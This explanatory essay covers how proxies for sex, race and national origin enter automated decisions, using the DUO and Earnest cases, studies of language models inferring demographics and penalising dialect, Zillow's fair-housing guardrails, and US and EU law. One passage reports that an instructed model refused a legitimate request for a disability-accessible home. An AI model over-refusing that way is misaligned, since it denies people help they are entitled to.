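When journalists raised suspicions of discrimination in 2023, DUO first answered that origin played no role because the algorithm did not contain it, as Cursor's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused* reported. It was true that the algorithm did not contain origin, but this described only what DUO had supplied, and the journalists were asking who got investigated.

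Holstege and colleagues sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters, using only the three inputs and the risk label. They then used national statistics to estimate how many students in each cluster were born outside Europe or had a parent who was.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical student | At university, far from parents | In higher professional education | In vocational education, near parents |
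| Number of students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Labeled high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

The age rule shows why checking each input separately could mislead. Younger students received more points, and as a group they were less likely to have a non-European background, so the rule alone should have slightly favored students with that background. But among students aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometer of their parents, those with a non-European background were strongly overrepresented, and that combination of age and distance scored near the top of the table.

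After the algorithm had applied its rules, DUO's staff looked at the students' details and chose whom to visit at home. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports figures from Statistics Netherlands showing that the algorithm was twice as likely to label students with a non-European background as high risk. After the manual selection, these students were 6.2 times as likely to receive a visit. Even among students the algorithm had labeled low risk, those with a non-European background were 1.8 times as likely to be visited.

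Statistics Netherlands could not tell whether the staff were prejudiced, and said their instructions could have had the same effect, for example by excluding student housing from home visits. PwC, a consulting firm that investigated for the education ministry, found that staff carried out more checks in areas where many immigrants lived (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Staff were also using proxies, so sending the algorithm's output to them made the disparity larger.

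DUO never showed that the three inputs were relevant in their own right. They plausibly were, since a student who lives very close to their parents has less reason to have moved out. But Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) found that the developers had relied on their "experiences" and "common sense", and that DUO neither substantiated the system nor evaluated it. Without evidence that the inputs were relevant, DUO had no objective justification for the unequal effect.

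DUO did not record migration background, which made the disparity harder to see. The first investigators had to guess students' backgrounds from surnames, and reliable figures came only when Statistics Netherlands matched the students to its own records. According to Amnesty International, DUO also did not properly investigate warnings from its own employees and from students' lawyers.

A student could owe more than €10,000 in repayments and fines, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). The minister stopped the algorithm in June 2023, and the government apologized in 2024 for indirect discrimination. It set aside €61 million for compensation, and in November 2024 it announced that it would reverse every decision based on the system. By then the algorithm had scored more than 350,000 students.

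### The Earnest settlement

The student lender Earnest Operations used a variable describing an applicant's school and a coded rule about immigration status, neither of which mentioned race or national origin. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with the company on July 10, 2025, and the *Assurance of Discontinuance* it filed in court gives the details. Earnest admitted no violation and denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

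The school variable was the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's measure of how often a school's former students default on their loans. Until September 2017, Earnest used it in its model for refinancing student loans, where a better score meant a better interest rate. The attorney general alleged that the variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms.

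This variable is a harder case than the insurer's postcode. A school's default rate might help predict an applicant's prospects, for example because its degrees lead to worse jobs. But a high rate also lowers the score of someone who has always paid on time, because other people from the same school defaulted. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested how the variable affected different groups. If that is true, the company would have had difficulty showing how much of the variable's predictive value came from its link to applicants' prospects.

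A model fitted to old decisions can also carry forward the influence of an input that its developers have since deleted, if other inputs are correlated with it. The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce the decisions made under the refinancing program.

Applicants had little chance of noticing when educational variables counted against them. When Earnest's employees refused a loan, they chose the reasons from a menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational variables that the models used, so employees who could not find the real reason picked another one.

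The coded rule refused every applicant who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder. Earnest applied it until June 2023, at the first stage, before anyone had assessed whether the applicant could repay. The attorney general alleged that this risked discriminating by national origin. Immigration status is not the same as national origin, but everyone the rule refused was a noncitizen, so the rule itself contained a proxy for national origin.

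Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the Cohort Default Rate or the school's rank in any model, and it may not refuse people automatically for lacking a green card. It must also test its models and coded refusal rules every year for unequal effects.

### Can exclusion harm the group it is supposed to protect?

In all three cases, the excluded characteristic came back and hurt people who had it. Some critics of exclusion worry instead that it may do harm even when it succeeds.

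In the insurer example, the postcode is a proxy that partly reveals a customer's group. Customers in group A cost the insurer $100 a year. They pay $132 on average when the model receives only the postcode, and $150 when it receives neither the postcode nor the group. If group A is women, excluding sex makes them pay for part of men's claims, and removing the postcode as well raises their premiums further.

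In criminal justice, women tend to reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex will overstate their risk. Suppose that 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women with a certain record reoffend, and that 80 percent of the people with this record are men. A model without data on sex would give everyone with this record a risk of 46 percent. That is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women. The error is larger for the women because there are fewer of them in the data. If judges detain everyone who scores above 40 percent, they will detain women who would have gone free under an accurate score.

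Something similar could happen to Maria. A recent gap in employment may often mean a lost job for men, but more often a period of leave that has ended for women. If so, the gap predicts missed payments better for men than for women. A model that does not receive sex has to treat the gap the same way for everyone, so Maria's score would fall partly because men who lost their jobs missed payments.

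Opponents of using sex reply that equal treatment forbids it even when it would make the prediction more accurate. They argue that a man with a clean driving record should not pay more because other men drive badly, and that he can do nothing to leave the group. The law against direct discrimination mostly follows this principle. The EU, for example, has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums since December 2012, even though sex helps predict claims.

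Every prediction from data judges a person by the records of others who look similar, whether it uses postcode or sex, so the principle that people deserve to be judged as individuals is not a complete argument for excluding sex. The argument has to rest on the narrower claim that sex and race have so often been used to exclude people that a society may rule them out and accept the resulting errors. I find that convincing for loans and insurance, where an error usually means a somewhat higher price, but I am much less comfortable with it when an error puts a woman in jail.

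Although the argument does not make it lawful to put the sex field back, it gives Maria's lender a reason to check whether its model is less accurate for women than for men, and to look for a permitted fact that explains any difference. If an applicant has a gap in employment, the obvious thing to ask for is the reason. Maria already gave hers in her letter, but the sentence that explains the gap also reveals her sex.

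## What if the characteristic is revealed in text, names or images?

Maternity leave is only one clue that can remain in a letter after code deletes the sex field. Maria could also have revealed her sex by mentioning her husband or her degree from a women's college. Another applicant's dialect might suggest their ethnic origin even if no single word does.

A credit model fitted to a lender's own data can use such clues only if those data connect them with repayment. A language model has already learned from its training text that people who write about returning from maternity leave are nearly always women, so it can infer Maria's sex even if the lender has never recorded it.

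### How much can a model infer from ordinary text?

In 2024, Staab and colleagues used 520 real Reddit profiles to show that language models can infer personal attributes from what people write, according to *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026). *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on people's conversations with an AI, but first deleted everything they had explicitly disclosed about themselves.

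The paper measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more members of each group and wrongly includes fewer other people. The model scored 0.76 for gender, compared with 0.52 for always guessing the most common answer. For country, the scores were 0.86 and 0.26, and for age they were 0.51 and 0.23.

A chat history contains much more text than a loan letter. Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested shorter samples from podcast transcripts. They gave models about 200 words from one speaker and 20 utterances from another, and asked how likely the two were to be the same sex. When the samples came from different episodes, the best model, GPT-5-mini, had an error rate of about 38 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For age, the models did little better than guessing. A short letter may therefore reveal little through style alone, and content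 such as Maria's maternity leave is the bigger problem.

Résumés contain many clues to protected characteristics, even without names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. From languages alone, Gemini 3 Flash inferred ethnicity with an F1 score of about 0.97. Languages did not help it infer gender, but several weak clues together did. Its score for gender rose from 0.47 to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with hobbies too.

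Across 18 models, the added details also changed how résumés with identical qualifications ranked. Those with details associated with Chinese men usually ranked highest, while those with details associated with Malay and Indian women ranked near the bottom. The researchers chose stereotypes, such as building computers for men and baking for women, so real résumés would probably reveal less.

A model can also guess wrong. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found that DeepSeek V4 attributed a teenager's formal exam answer to an adult in 90 percent of trials. Lee used only three texts, so we can't tell how common such errors are. But a model could treat an applicant as a member of a group they don't belong to.

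### Dialect

Hofmann and colleagues first showed that language models make harsher judgments about people who write in African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. *Dialect vs Demographics*, a 2026 paper that summarizes their work, notes that models such as GPT-4 described Black people positively when the text stated their race, but still judged them negatively when only the dialect suggested it.

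Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found the same problem in 19 newer models, including GPT-5. He wrote 15 short self-introductions with the same content in both standard English and the dialect, then asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models called the dialect version professional 77 percentage points less often. They judged its writer educated 69 points less often and hireable 30.5 points less often. All 19 models showed a gap in the same direction on each question.

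The first gap is less surprising if "professional" partly means "written in standard English", as it arguably does, but that reasoning doesn't apply to hireability. However, Törnberg added the dialect's features systematically, so his texts may contain more of them than most people's letters to a bank.

Names had a much smaller effect than dialect, and in the opposite direction. All 19 models rated people with names associated with Black Americans as more hireable than people with names associated with white Americans, by an average of 3 points. An employer who ran a paired test changing only the names would conclude that the model slightly favored Black candidates and miss the penalty for dialect.

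The penalty may also depend on how the employer uses the model. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 tweets in the dialect, and a standard English version of each, for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gaps in ratings were larger when a model rated both versions together than separately, although some other versions of Llama did not show this consistently. A firm that asks a model to rank applicants should therefore not rely on a test in which the model scored them one at a time.

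### Gender in insurance claims

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2026 study by Huang, Shamim and colleagues, tested six models on 1,388 vehicle insurance claims. The claims included an accident photo and details of the vehicle and its coverage. The models had to decide whether each claim was eligible, how severe the damage was and how much to pay.

The researchers signaled gender with a field and a matching first name: James for "Male", Mary for "Female", Alex for "Non-binary" and Taylor for "Not Specified". They removed the name in half the conditions but always kept the gender field. They also varied whether the model received a written description of the accident. The experiment produced 133,248 evaluations.

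Of 432 comparisons between gender categories, nine showed a statistically significant gap, and seven of those came from GPT-4o. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one each, while Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had none. Only one of the nine gaps was between men and women, with GPT-4o awarding men $128 more when it received the name but no description.

Removing the name changed GPT-4o's gender gaps but did not eliminate them. With the name, GPT-4o often awarded the most to claimants whose gender was "Not Specified", by $142 to $288 in the significant comparisons. That pattern disappeared when the name was removed and the description was kept, but GPT-4o then awarded non-binary claimants $236 more than men. It showed no significant gaps when both the name and the description were removed, even though it still received the gender field.

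The results for "Not Specified" suggest that a rule layer should leave out the whole line containing "Female" rather than replace the word with "Not Specified", which could still affect the model's output. Whenever GPT-4o favored "Not Specified", the name Taylor was also present, so the words themselves may not have caused the gap. Leaving out the line removes any effect they might have.

### Removing names and pronouns

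The simplest defense for free text is to remove names and pronouns. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) shows why removing names alone is not enough. The study used 8,992 real letters recommending doctors for a US training program, with the applicants' names removed. A small language model trained to guess the applicant's sex scored 0.999 out of 1, because the letters still contained words such as "she" and "Ms."

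Removing pronouns helps less with a letter like Maria's. She refers to herself as "I", which reveals nothing, and the maternity leave stays in.

Descriptions can matter as much as names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on male and female versions of 2,484 anonymized résumés, with work history, education and skills kept identical. Each model played both a regular recruiter and a senior hiring expert. A separate test on 300 résumés changed only the name, title and pronouns. Where these changes had a detectable effect, they explained roughly a third to three fifths of the full gap between the male and female versions. Describing the candidate in words associated with men instead of women raised the model's estimate in all eight combinations of model and role.

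A lender loses almost no useful information by removing Maria's name, but removing gendered pronouns can make a sentence unclear. If an applicant's reference reads "he ran up the debts and she paid them off", a program that changes both pronouns to "they" hides who borrowed the money and who repaid it.

### Word lists

The lender can add more words to the program's list, such as "husband", "maternity" and "sorority". Alexander and colleagues did this with two published lists of gendered words. To keep the sentences grammatical, they changed every male term in the letters to its female equivalent, so "he" became "she" and "father" became "mother".

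The best model's score for guessing the applicant's sex fell from 0.999 to 0.577, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The researchers describe the remaining signal as substantial, but I think the list removed most of what these small, older models could use. The best model was right about 63 percent of the time, while always guessing "male" would have been right 69 percent of the time.

They then masked other words that seemed to help the models, which lowered the best model's score only a little further, to between 0.55 and 0.56. The words that had influenced its predictions included "research" and "leadership". Someone choosing a doctor would want to know about both, so this step removed useful information for a small gain. It also left some sentences incomplete.

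A word list can work less well on other texts. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, a 2026 paper, studied German résumés written by language models. Gender was still easy to recover after the researchers anonymized the résumés and made the wording gender-neutral, because a few ordinary words, such as *Fachkraft* (skilled worker) and *Sport*, indicated it. Ethnicity was much harder to recover. An applicant who asks a chatbot to draft her letter might unknowingly include words that reveal her gender.

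A list also can't cover every way of saying the same thing. Maria could write "after the twins were born" instead of "after maternity leave". Dialect is partly grammar, so deleting words would not remove it.

### A trained classifier and Zillow's comparison

A classifier is a model trained to sort texts into categories. Unlike a word list, it can use context. The US property company Zillow compared a classifier with a word list and an instruction while developing a chat assistant for home buyers, and described the results in *Navigating Fair Housing Guardrails in LLMs* (2024).

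Zillow wanted to prevent steering, which means guiding people toward or away from neighborhoods because of a protected characteristic. It used three sample requests: one for a neighborhood with a particular ethnic makeup, one for apartments that do not accept housing assistance, and one for homes suitable for a person with disabilities. The assistant should refuse the first two and answer the third.

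The instruction was to obey fair housing law and politely refuse any request that referred to a protected class. With it, the model caught most violations but also refused the request for an accessible home. Such refusals would have made it harder for disabled people to find somewhere to live.

The word list had a similar problem. Including "disabilities" would block people looking for accessible homes, and including "Indian" would block searches in Indian Wells, California. Zillow therefore recommended listing only phrases that are almost always a violation, such as "do not accept Section 8", which refers to a housing assistance program. A list that short would miss the request about ethnic makeup. The classifier handled all three requests correctly.

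In a later paper, *FairHome*, Zillow researchers Bagalkotkar, Karmakar and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on about 75,000 labeled examples and tested it on 100 separate requests. They also asked general language models whether each request complied with the law, with and without examples in the prompt.

| Method | Share of violations caught | Share of flagged requests that were violations |
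|---|---|---|
| Word list | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 38% | 100% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 60% | 81% |
| Mistral Large, with examples | 78% | 91% |
| Trained classifier | 84% | 100% |

The classifier did best but still missed about one violation in six. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 requests, and newer language models would probably do better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4's low score without examples can't be compared directly with Zillow's earlier finding that an instruction caught most violations, because that instruction told the model to refuse any mention of a protected class, while here the models had to judge whether a request was lawful.

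Zillow decided to use all three methods together, checking both the user's request and the model's reply. It kept much of this design for the app it launched in ChatGPT in 2025. Zillow gives ChatGPT guidance on fair housing, runs the classifier on incoming requests, and removes any neighborhood description that the classifier flags. Staff also test the app and review its output. Zillow still warns that "there's always a chance something could slip through".

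Maria's lender could not simply copy Zillow's classifier. Zillow's assistant should answer a legitimate request for a ground-floor bedroom "because I use a wheelchair," but a lender that wants to keep disability out of a decision needs a filter that catches those same words. The lender would need its own examples, labeled according to whether a sentence reveals a characteristic.

The lender would also have to decide what to do with each sentence the classifier flags. Deleting Maria's sentence would remove her sex, but also her explanation for the gap and the fact that she is back at work full-time. A language model could instead rewrite the sentence, changing "maternity leave" to "a period of leave". *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, a 2026 paper on rewriting text, prompts its model to make details more general without inventing anything. In its example, the model must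 not turn "my husband and I have a dog" into "my partner and I have a cat". Rewriting keeps more information than deletion, but the lender then depends on the model to find every clue and keep the facts unchanged.

### Extracting a fixed set of facts

The lender doesn't need to clean the letter if the model that decides never receives it. One model reads the letter and fills in a short form. Code checks that every answer is on a list of allowed values. Then code or a second model makes the decision using only the form and the permitted fields from the application.

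| Question on the form | Allowed answers | Answer for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| What is the loan for? | Vehicle, home, existing debt, other | Vehicle |
| Has the applicant had a gap in employment? | No, yes and it has ended, yes and it continues | Yes and it has ended |
| What is the applicant's current work? | Full-time, part-time, none | Full-time |

The form doesn't contain the words "maternity leave" or any trace of Maria's writing style. If two letters produce the same form, the rest of the system cannot treat them differently. An allowlist gives the same guarantee for structured fields.

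The form can still contain proxies, such as the gap in employment. If the lender also asks the reason for the gap, the answer "planned leave" would reveal less than "parental leave", because it could also mean study or military service. How well this hides Maria's sex depends on how many men give the same answer.

The first model still reads the whole letter, so any bias in how it fills in the form will affect the decision. Törnberg's experiment is a warning because his models also read a text and answered yes-or-no questions about it. If the lender's form asked "Does the applicant seem responsible?", the first model could turn a prejudice about dialect into a "no", and nothing in the second model's input would show where that answer came from.

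The form should therefore ask for facts, not impressions. Törnberg found the largest gaps in judgments such as "professional" and "educated". Models may also make more mistakes about plain facts in dialect, but he did not test this. Kondapally and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave worse replies to some English dialects, partly because they understood those dialects less well. In African American Vernacular English, "I be working weekends" means that the speaker regularly works weekends. A model that misses this could record the wrong work pattern.

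Such errors are easier to find than bias in a final score. The lender can write two letters with the same facts, one in standard English and one in dialect, and compare the forms. Any difference is a mistake, whereas two different loan scores might only reflect the model's randomness. The lender can also ask for the sentence that supports each answer, so a person can check it.

The same approach could work for photographs. In the insurance study, GPT-4o wrote a description of each accident without demographic details, but the models judging the claims also received the photo, so any photo that showed the driver could still reveal those details. An insurer could instead have one model list the damaged parts and give only that list to the model judging the claim. This would lose details that affect the cost of a repair, such as the depth of a dent. The first model could also rate the damage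 as minor or severe, which would preserve some of that information but again rely on the model's judgment.

A form also leaves out any fact its designers did not expect. Suppose Maria had written that she would start a better-paid job next month and had enclosed the signed contract. None of the three questions covers this, so the information would never reach the model deciding on her loan. The lender could add a box for "anything else relevant", but the first model might then write "recently returned from maternity leave" in it.

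## What must a firm be able to show under current law?

Suppose Maria's lender refuses her loan, and a regulator or court asks it to account for the decision. What it must show depends on where it operates and what the loan is for, but the duties fall under five headings.

| What the lender must show | Personal loan in the US | Home loan in the US | Personal loan in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did not use sex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
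| It did not choose a proxy for sex on purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any unequal outcome is justified | Only under some state laws | Yes | Yes |
| It gave the reasons for refusing | Yes | Yes | On request |
| A person reviewed the case | No general federal duty | No general federal duty | On request |

The burden of proof also differs. In the US, the complainant normally has to prove discrimination. In the EU, once the complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove there was none, so a lender with poor records is in a worse position there.

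### The characteristic was not used

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to consider an applicant's sex, or their refusal to state it, in any part of a credit decision. Another provision, which closely fits Maria's letter, forbids lenders to judge whether someone can repay by using statistics about who is likely to have children and lose income as a result. If a model marked Maria down because mothers often leave work, the lender could break this rule even without giving the model her sex.

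If the lender removed the sex field with code, its log is good evidence of that, but if it relied on an instruction to ignore the field, the log could count against it by showing that the model received the applicant's sex. The CFPB reasons in its 2026 rule that merely asking about marital status or age, outside the purposes the act allows, is direct evidence that a lender may have considered it. Sending the answer to the model that makes the decision seems like stronger evidence than asking.

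A 2004 EU directive banned insurers from setting prices by sex, but it let countries exempt insurers that had accurate statistics showing that sex was a determining factor. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged the exemption. In March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down because it had no end date and so could have allowed unequal treatment indefinitely. The exemption ended on December 21, 2012.

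The ruling did not ban every input that correlates with sex. In guidance on the ruling, the European Commission accepted such inputs if they are true risk factors in their own right, and gave engine size in car insurance as an example. The invented insurer in Teuber and Beckert's example used engine power only to detect aggressive drivers, so to meet this condition it would need evidence that powerful engines themselves lead to larger claims.

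### No one chose a proxy on purpose

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove liability under the federal credit act for unintended effects, effective July 21. According to the CFPB's official commentary, neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and the lender "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those characteristics.

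Suppose two lenders refuse everyone who has been out of work for more than three months in the past two years. One adopted the rule after finding that such gaps predict missed payments. The other adopted it because a manager wanted fewer customers who might take maternity leave. Only the second lender is liable under the amended regulation.

The model's inputs and outputs do not show which of these two cases applies. The evidence is in records from when people chose the criterion, such as emails, minutes and earlier test results. A lender should record who proposed each field on its allowlist, what the field is supposed to predict and what evidence supports that, because an explanation written after a complaint is less convincing.

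The law is less clear if the first lender later learns that its rule refuses far more women than men and keeps it anyway. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting "because of" a harmful effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If courts read the credit rule the same way, knowing about the effect would not by itself make the lender liable, though it could help a complainant argue that the stated reason was a pretext.

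The new text covers "advantaging" as well as "disadvantaging". A lender that replaced the employment rule with another criterion to approve more women could face a claim from a man it refused. Its defense would be stronger if it could show that the new criterion predicts repayment at least as well as the old one.

This makes lenders nervous about testing. Several lenders or their trade groups asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate the makeup of their applicant pool and check their policies for unequal effects. The CFPB declined, saying that guidance on compliance with the credit act would be "too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation, and that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to explain other laws. It also left it to the courts to decide whether a statistical imbalance could by itself prove intentional discrimination.

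So the CFPB did not forbid statistical testing, but it did not explicitly protect lenders who do it. Elsewhere in the rule, it expressed concern that fear of liability makes lenders analyze applicants' protected status and then change their policies to balance the results. A lender can reduce the legal risk by separating measurement from decisions. Counting refusals by sex does not treat any applicant differently, while adding points to women's scores does. Changing the model after seeing the count falls between the two.

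Regulation B has long had a narrow protection for self-testing, which lets a lender keep some results confidential if it corrects the likely violations it finds. The protection covers tests that produce new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers, and might cover a paired test with invented applications. It does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, such as a count of last year's refusals.

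### Unequal outcomes are justified

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognized indirect discrimination under its "effects test". A practice with a legitimate business reason could still be unlawful if another practice would have met the same need with less unequal results. Both lenders that used the employment rule would have had to defend it under that test.

A home lender must still account for unintended discriminatory effects. The Fair Housing Act applies to loans to buy, improve or borrow against a home, and the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the act covers such effects. The US housing department has proposed removing its own rules on them. In *FTC abandons disparate impact and unfair discrimination enforcement*, the law firm Husch Blackwell describes the proposal as still pending. Removing the rules would leave the Court's reading of the act in place. Employers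 are in a similar position, because Congress wrote the burdens of proof for unintended effects into employment law in 1991.

Maria's car loan falls outside the Fair Housing Act, so state law matters most. Every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumers' lawyers. Not all of these laws cover unintended effects, but New Jersey's do, and rules the state adopted in December 2025 apply this coverage to lending, as Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* reports.

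States have moved in different directions since the federal retreat. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a lenders' trade association, lists Illinois and New Jersey as preserving or strengthening liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17, 2026, that civil rights protections in lending and other fields remain enforceable. After Massachusetts settled with Earnest, the law firm Frost Brown Todd advised lenders in *Disparate impact discrimination in AI underwriting alleged against student loan company* to keep managing disparate impact risk and avoid abrupt changes to their fair lending policies.

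### The argument over the 2026 rule

The legal dispute is about the wording of the credit act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and the other listed grounds. The Fair Housing Act also forbids a seller or landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and in 2015 the Supreme Court treated that phrase, which refers to results, as centrally important. The CFPB reasons that the credit act contains no such phrase and so prohibits only intentional discrimination.

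Critics answer that the same ruling also applied to the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, which has no phrase about results and is worded much like the credit act. The CFPB replies that the home-loan section includes an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The credit act's exemptions, by contrast, make sense even without liability for unintended effects.

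History supports the critics. A 1976 Senate report described courts and agencies as "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". Regulators adopted the effects test the following year and kept it for almost five decades, and Congress amended the act several times without removing it. The CFPB, however, gives committee reports and congressional silence little weight against the text. Court decisions don't settle whether the act covers unintended effects. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, with little analysis of its wording, and two have assumed so without deciding.

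The two sides also disagree about the consequences. The CFPB worries that the effects test pushes lenders to take race and sex into account when they design policies, which the act was meant to prevent. It also thinks uncertainty about liability deters lenders from adopting new methods, including AI models that could help them lend to more people. Some supporters add that examiners applied the test inconsistently. NCLC and other opponents argue that intent is hard to prove, especially when a model that few people understand approves and prices the loans.

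The opponents are right that a model can use proxies without anyone intending it, so a law limited to intent will miss many of these cases. But that is an argument about what the law should be, and it doesn't show that the CFPB misread the act. The CFPB responds that Congress chose to leave such effects without a remedy. It adopted the proposal unchanged, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it.

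The National Fair Housing Alliance, a California nonprofit and two companies sued in Washington on May 27, 2026, to challenge the CFPB's revised ECOA rule. The companies have a commercial stake, since one sells statistical analysis to lenders and the other develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the last briefs are due on January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects an appeal whoever wins, and thinks the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group, with NCLC among their lawyers, filed a second suit on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

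A lender that follows the amended regulation in good faith has some protection even if a court later strikes down the amendment, because the credit act shields lenders that relied on an official rule. That protection does not extend to claims under state law, so a lender that operates in many states has good reason to keep its evidence that unequal outcomes are justified.

### What insurance regulators ask for

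US states regulate insurance, and their laws against unfair discrimination traditionally focus on whether a price matches the expected cost of the customer's claims. An insurer could defend charging more in a particular postcode by showing that claims are higher there.

A law Colorado passed in 2021 requires more of insurers that use outside consumer data, such as shopping habits, or models built on them. The insurer may be discriminating unfairly if the data correlate with a characteristic such as race and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome that "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice". Under this wording, one could argue either way about the insurer with two postcodes. Its higher price in the second postcode matches average claims there, but only because more members of the costlier group live there.

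A Colorado regulation also requires insurers to govern and document their use of such data. It has covered life insurers since 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in 2025. A separate draft regulation from September 2023 proposed a numerical test for life insurance. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare approval rates. If a group's rate was at least 5 percentage points below that of white applicants, and the gap was statistically significant, the insurer would have to examine which inputs contributed to it. The draft applied a similar 5 percent threshold to premiums.

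Many other states have adopted a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, issued in December 2023. Under the bulletin, regulators expect each insurer to have a written program for its AI systems, with named people responsible, records that a regulator can inspect, and checks on models bought from suppliers. The bulletin encourages testing for bias but sets no threshold. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) and the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) remind insurers that existing law applies in full to decisions that AI makes or supports. The NAIC is also piloting a way to evaluate insurers' AI and is extending the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands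 Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

A Connecticut proposal would go further by requiring insurers to test AI in underwriting and claims on an ongoing basis and to have mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. Rodriguez (2026) reported the proposal on December 4 in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*.

Ongoing testing makes sense because adding two paragraphs to a prompt can change a model's bias substantially. A limit enforced in code, such as a maximum payout without human approval, would help an insurer meet the duty to halt unauthorized actions. It would not reveal discrimination, so the insurer would still need to test for it.

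The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion in August 2025 advising national supervisors on how to apply existing insurance law to AI. It covers systems that the EU's AI Act does not prohibit or class as high-risk, such as those that price car insurance. EIOPA expects insurers to match their precautions to the risk, make reasonable efforts to remove bias from their data, monitor results, keep records and provide human oversight. Unlike Colorado's draft, the opinion sets no numerical limit on the gap between groups.

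The AI Act's high-risk systems include those that price life and health insurance, assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Their makers must examine the training data for bias, build in logging and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for these uses until December 2, 2027, at the latest. A firm should therefore check the current timetable.

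### The applicant received the real reasons

A US lender that refuses Maria must notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must either give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, citing the lender's "internal standards" or her failure to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. NCLC notes that the 2026 amendment did not change the rules on these notices or on keeping records.

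The reasons must also describe the factors the lender actually considered. This is hard to show for a language model, because a reason can pass the lender's reason check without having affected the score.

A lender can meet the requirement more easily if the language model only extracts facts and a simple formula makes the decision. Suppose the formula deducts 12 points for an employment gap and 3 for existing debts, and Maria misses the cut-off by 7. The gap is then a main reason for the denial, and the lender can show the arithmetic.

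European law can also require an explanation of an automated decision. In a case decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data, and that handing over an algorithm would not be enough. It suggested that showing how different personal data would have changed the result might help. In Maria's case, the lender could tell her that the same application without the gap would have passed.

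### A person reviewed the case

US federal credit law does not generally require human review of a credit refusal. In the EU, people have a right not to face a significant decision based solely on automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with their explicit consent. Even when a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

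A firm can't avoid this rule just by splitting the process between two companies. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier whose language model scores applications that a lender then accepts or refuses.

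A newer consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, is more specific about loans such as Maria's. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have the lender review the decision.

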